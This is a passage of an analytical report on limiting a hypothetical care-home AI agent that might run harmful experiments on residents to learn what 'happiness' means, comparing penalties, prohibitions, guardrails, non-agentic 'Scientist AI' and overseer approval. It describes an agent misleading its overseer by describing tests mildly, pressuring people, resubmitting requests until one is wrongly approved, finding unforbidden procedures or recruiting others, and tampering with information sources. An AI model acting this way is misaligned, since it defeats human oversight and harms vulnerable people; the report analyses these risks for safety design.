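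It is also unclear how to choose λ in the first place. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to do so and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. They adjust λ as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss people will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.3 and α at 1%, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.297, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.003. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, assuming that a harmless default action is always available and that someone observes the losses.

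This method suits frequent, moderate harms better than dissections. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day could do ten seriously harmful things a day and still meet a 1% target. If designers set the target to zero, λ never falls, so each mistake makes the agent permanently more cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Forbidding invasive tests

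A prohibition removes the test from the agent's options, however large N is. With 10,000 units at stake, the agent asks people and gets 9,000 units, when the test would have yielded 9,950. With a billion at stake, it still doesn't run the test, and gives up almost 100 million units.

Krakovna and colleagues consider constraints too inflexible for avoiding side effects in general. An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can't make an omelette, however much people want one. They accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. The inflexibility is an advantage for anyone who thinks that dissecting a resident can't be justified, however many people would benefit.

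A prohibition still leaves the agent with its motive. With 10,000 units at stake, a perfect test outside the prohibition is worth 1,000 units more than asking, minus whatever harm the agent counts. The agent might find a procedure that nobody thought to forbid, or recruit someone else to perform a forbidden one, much as the ExploitGym agents recruited one another. The prohibition therefore has to cover a class of acts, including acts that the agent arranges or encourages, and the agent has to recognize which acts belong to that class.

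### A rule that depends on the concepts in doubt

Suppose designers forbid the care system from harming humans to learn what "happiness" refers to. The system isn't sure whether the resident with advanced dementia counts as human in the sense they intended. To apply the rule, it needs to know what "human" refers to, and examining her brain might help. But the rule forbids the examination if she is human, which is what the examination is meant to determine.

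The designers could add a second rule that forbids the agent from using invasive tests to learn what "human" refers to. The agent would then need to know what "invasive" refers to. It might be sure that surgery is invasive but unsure about sleep deprivation, or about a conversation designed to make someone cry. A third rule could limit how the agent investigates "invasive", but every such rule uses some concept, and the agent may be unsure what that concept refers to as well.

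An agent that had to resolve all these doubts first would never get started. If it acted on its best guess instead, the prohibition would not protect people whose status was in doubt. For example, if the system thought there was a 40% chance that the resident counted as human, its best guess would be that she didn't, and the prohibition would not apply to her. A penalty would still count 40% of the harm to her.

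The designers could forbid a list of physical acts that the system can recognize without further inquiry, such as cutting skin, injecting substances or holding someone down, but this might not end the regress. The list would also forbid insulin injections, so it would need an exception for medical care, which is another concept the system could be unsure about. The list would also cover only the methods its writers had thought of, so the concept of an invasive test would splinter, in Armstrong's terms, as soon as the agent found a new way to hurt people. For example, an agent that isolated a resident for a month to see how loneliness affected her reports would break none of the rules.

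A good reply to the regress is that, before obeying, an agent needs to settle what "human" refers to only if the rule protects humans and nothing else. If the rule protects everything that *might* be human from everything that *might* be harm, it covers the resident even when the agent is unsure whether she is human, so the agent can obey without finding out.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that would work much like this. A separate AI system would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. It could also refer ambiguous cases to people.

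A guardrail of this kind would reverse the effect of doubt about whether the subject is human. In the worked example, that doubt made the agent more willing to run the test. If the guardrail rejects anything with more than a 1% chance of harming a human, even a 10% chance that the subject is human blocks the test, whatever the value of N. An agent might still look for subjects that it considered almost certainly not human, but it would no longer gain anything by choosing the resident with dementia over the others.

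But such a wide rule could forbid ordinary care. Suppose the guardrail checks actions against 100 interpretations of "harm", and a change of menu has an independent 1% chance of violating each. The chance that it violates at least one is 63%. Real interpretations overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, but a longer list still makes rejection more likely. Doing nothing may not be safe either, because a resident who doesn't get her heart medication could die. If the rule covers omissions, the system may have no permitted option, but if it doesn't, the system could learn a lot by withholding treatment and observing the results.

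The wide rule also fails when the agent should have doubts but doesn't. A system could be sure that a resident who never responds feels nothing, much like the model that mistook Diogenes's chicken for a human. An interpretation that the system gives zero probability can't trigger the guardrail, just as evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero in Russell's argument.

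Even so, the reply makes the designers' task much easier. The system no longer has to identify what "human" refers to, only to keep the right answer on its list of possibilities. The designers could help by listing the residents by name and specifying that each one counts, whatever the system concludes about her brain. This would protect the residents without a definition of "human", though it wouldn't protect visitors or the residents of other homes.

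Armstrong mentioned a similar choice on AXRP. He said legal equality has been fairly easy to extend because humans are relatively clearly separated from everything else, and that human rights would be more complicated if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. People could respond to such borderline cases by drawing the boundary widely, or by not creating them or not allowing them to exist. The second option is reasonable as a policy about which new creatures to breed or build, but it would be dangerous as a rule for an agent, which might get rid of whoever made the boundary around "human" unclear.

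### Acting where every candidate agrees

Designers could restrict the care system to actions that improve smiles, satisfied reports and brain states together, so that it wouldn't need to determine which of them is happiness. One version gives the system a *conservative concept* of happiness, which covers only cases that resemble the clearest training examples in every respect. The nurses' records included no one in the middle of a euphoric high, so the system would have no reason to induce one.

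But a conservative concept leaves out some people who are happy. The contented woman with Parkinson's disease doesn't smile, so she isn't a clear case. A system designed to make every resident a clear case might try to alter her face. To prevent this, designers would have to tell it that people outside the concept may still be happy and that it should leave them as they are.

Armstrong suggests another approach, which is to combine the candidates in a way that has diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their values. This ranks options by the product of their values. In the report's first table, better meals scored 5 under each of the three hypotheses, for a product of 125. The euphoric drug scored 4, 2 and 10, for a product of 80. The injection that fixes the face in a smile scored −2 under two hypotheses, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so this rule excludes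 it.

He thinks that people's values are well suited to this. Nobody can say exactly how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most people's answers wouldn't lead to a world without art or a world without people. Similarly, he thinks many different trade-offs between liberty and freedom from pain would lead to very good worlds.

The effect on the worked example depends on whether the agent ever drops a hypothesis. If it must keep considering both hypotheses whatever it learns, it always chooses the hedge, which yields 0.6N under both, because each specialized policy yields N under one and nothing under the other. The test can't change this choice, so the agent has no reason to run it at any value of N.

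Suppose the agent may drop a hypothesis once it has ruled it out. People's answers are right only 90% of the time, so asking them never rules a hypothesis out, and the agent would still hedge afterwards. The perfect test does rule one out and raises the result from 0.6N to N − 50, which the agent prefers once N is greater than 125. Diminishing returns therefore make the test more attractive if certainty is the only way out of the compromise. Armstrong doesn't discuss this problem, but it resembles the one with Buchak's cautious agents, who also undervalued asking people because the answer might be wrong.

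Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different objection. He wants his bank balance to be high. One extension of this value is to always want a high balance. Another is to want a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one from then on. Everything he has done so far fits both. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two extensions are exact opposites, so no outcome is good under both and no compromise is possible.

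A goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, since a world can have more of both. But Armstrong conceded that conservative combination doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and called it "more a placeholder than a full method". He still thought an agent could usually ignore candidates like Filan's, because if somebody really wanted his balance to fall after a certain date, something he says or does should show it. Without that evidence, an agent should no more expect his values to flip than the laws of physics.

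This answer is convincing for the bank account, but in a care home the candidates could really be opposites. When the resident with advanced dementia lies still, she may be at peace or too distressed to move. Medical evidence supports both possibilities, so the system can't dismiss either as an arbitrary flip. Suppose it gives them equal probability, and making her stiller is worth 100 if stillness means peace and −100 if it means distress. Making her stiller is then worth 0 on average. Learning which is right would be worth 100, because the system could then make her stiller or less still accordingly. When the candidates are opposed, an agent restricted to changes that are improvements under both can't act on the matter, and this is also when it has the most to gain from a test.

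### Learning before acting, or without acting

An agent that starts with a better grasp of human concepts should need fewer harmful experiments to learn what people value. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this with written descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People scored each action's morality from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were.

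The agent then played a game of 1,000 steps. At each step it chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's morality score. Actions scoring below 50 counted as bad. The agent used a fixed measure of similarity to predict the scores of actions it hadn't tried. If its measure resembled people's, a low reward for stealing candy would also lead it to avoid worse kinds of theft.

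Wynn and colleagues compared agents that used the human similarity judgments with agents that judged similarity by the length of the description.

| What the agent was learning | Bad actions with human similarity judgments | Bad actions with text length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 38 | 594 |
| Honesty | 35 | 633 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 |
| The length of the description | 72 | 31 |

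The last row is a check that human judgments are not simply better at everything, but text length is an easy contrast because it has almost nothing to do with morality. Comparing the similarity judgments of various language models gave less clear results. Models whose judgments were closer to people's overall led to slightly more bad actions while the agent was learning about morality (a correlation of 0.14), but far fewer when it faced actions it had never tried (−0.69).

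Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models play the game directly. Most averaged less than one bad action over the whole learning process, and the worst averaged about three. This supports the suggestion that an agent should learn from text before it interacts with people. But the descriptions were short and the scores were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the game contained few of the borderline cases in which an agent would be likely to experiment.

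Reading would still only raise the threshold for the invasive test. If reading and asking together left 1% doubt, the threshold would be 5,000.

Bengio and colleagues would go further and separate learning from acting altogether. Their proposed system, *Scientist AI*, combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. It keeps no goals or memory from one question to the next. During training it adjusts only its own parameters to fit a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its results by changing anything in the outside world.

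Science often requires experiments, and Bengio and colleagues explain how the system would help to choose them:

1. The system forms several theories that fit the existing data and gives each a probability.
2. A generator proposes experiments, favouring those with a higher expected information gain about the theories.
3. The guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical proposals.
4. People carry out or simulate the experiments that remain, and the results go back into the data.

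A second network would learn to estimate information gain from imagined experiments, which would make the generator more efficient to train. The system would pick an experiment and a theory, then predict a result assuming the theory was true. Bengio and colleagues also recognize that an AI designing real experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding such tampering from what counts as an experiment and having the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations can't affect.

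Information gain doesn't account for the subjects' suffering. If the generator proposed experiments in proportion to their information gain, it would suggest the perfect test (1 bit) about 65% of the time and the harmless question (0.53 bits) about 35% of the time. Only the guardrail and the people who decide which experiments to carry out would protect the subjects.

Those people would face the same choice the agent did. A care company with 10,000 units at stake gains 950 by running the test, and some companies might run it. But people are already subject to laws and research ethics committees, and they have less trouble recognizing a dementia patient as human. An agent that acts on its own could also run a thousand tests before anyone noticed, while a system that only makes proposals has to wait for somebody to act on them.

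When Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI, it was an untested research plan. They warned that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, carrying out the answers and reporting what happened. A care company might be tempted to do this, because a system that only answers questions can't run a home.

### Asking permission for each test

Designers could instead let the agent act but require it to get an overseer's approval before each test. Whether a test goes ahead then depends on the overseer as well as on N. If the overseer refuses every invasive test, the requirement has the same effect as a prohibition. If the overseer approves whatever benefits the most people, the requirement has no effect, because the agent would propose the test only when N was above 500.

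Unlike the human in the Off-Switch Game, an overseer may know only what the agent tells her. Suppose the care system asks to give a resident five milligrams of some compound "to resolve uncertainty about her affective state". To judge the request properly, the overseer would have to know that:

- The compound will paralyse the resident's face for an hour, and she will be awake and frightened.
- The test can show whether she still reports satisfaction when she can't smile, but not which of the two "happiness" refers to.
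- The system would improve the meals whatever the result, so the answer might make no difference.
- The system could learn nearly as much by talking to people who already have facial paralysis.

The first point is about harm, which an overseer would probably think to ask about. The others are about the value of the information, which is harder to judge from outside. An overseer who overestimates what a test can show will approve too many tests, even if she understands the harm perfectly.

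Garber and colleagues' results suggest that a partial explanation may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to ask Scientist AI for more detail about any part of an explanation, although they expect some of its predictions to remain hard to interpret fully. An overseer could use such a system to check another agent's account of a test, which would be safer than relying on the agent. The agent gains 950 from an approval when 10,000 units are at stake, so it has a reason to describe the test mildly.

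An agent whose learning is uninfluenceable would still have this motive. It would gain nothing by pressuring people into a convenient answer about its goal, but permission obtained by pressure would let it run the test. Designers would have to make the agent care about how it gets permission as well as whether it does.

An agent can also get past an overseer by asking repeatedly. If she mistakenly approves 5% of unacceptable requests, and her mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. She could refuse to consider the same test twice, but then she would have to recognize a reworded request. Reviewing everything the system does would be impossible in a large home. If only tests need approval, the system has to decide what counts as a test, and the regress returns. For example, it would have to decide whether serving a new dessert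 is a test if the purpose is to see who smiles.

An overseer's approval is also different from the subject's consent. The overseer might agree to sacrifice one resident's comfort for the sake of the others, just as the agent would. Designers could require the resident's agreement too, which would protect those who can refuse, but the system would then have to determine whether a confused man's nod counts as agreement. For the resident with advanced dementia, who can't agree to anything, the simplest safe rule is to treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

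### What each limit costs in useful knowledge

With 10,000 units at stake, the limits lead to very different results. The table includes the harm of 50 whenever the agent runs the test, and omits the penalty, which affects the agent's choice but not the residents.

| Limit | What the agent does | Chance that it picks the right policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Runs the test | 100% | 9,950 |
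| Penalty of 200 | Runs the test | 100% | 9,950 |
| Prohibition on invasive tests | Asks people | 90% | 9,000 |
| Permission, if the overseer refuses | Asks people | 90% | 9,000 |
| Permanent mix of both candidates | Hedges | Doesn't choose between them | 6,000 |
| Reading first, leaving a doubt of 1% | Runs the test | 100% | 9,950 |
| Reading first, with a prohibition | Acts on what it has read and heard | 99% | 9,900 |

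The agent loses no knowledge to the penalty at this scale, because the penalty doesn't stop it from doing anything. The penalty restricts the agent only when N is between 500 and 2,500. In that range, the agent asks people and gives up at most 200 units. The agent loses the most under the permanent mix, because it ignores even the harmless answers people give it. It would lose much less if it found a better hedge.

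The net loss from a prohibition is the remaining doubt multiplied by N, minus the 50 units of harm it avoids. That loss is 950 units when the agent has only one person's answer to go on, and 50 after extensive reading. Reading therefore greatly reduces the loss from a rule against experimenting on people, though it doesn't reliably stop an agent from running such experiments. Evidence gathered without harm can't always reduce the doubt this far, because people may share the same mistakes about what makes them happy.

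A rule against invasive tests would also disadvantage some residents more than others. Those who can talk would lose little, because the system can ask them questions and watch what they choose. The system would learn least about the woman with advanced dementia. The rule would spare her the experiments, but the system might go on caring for her without knowing whether her stillness meant peace or distress.
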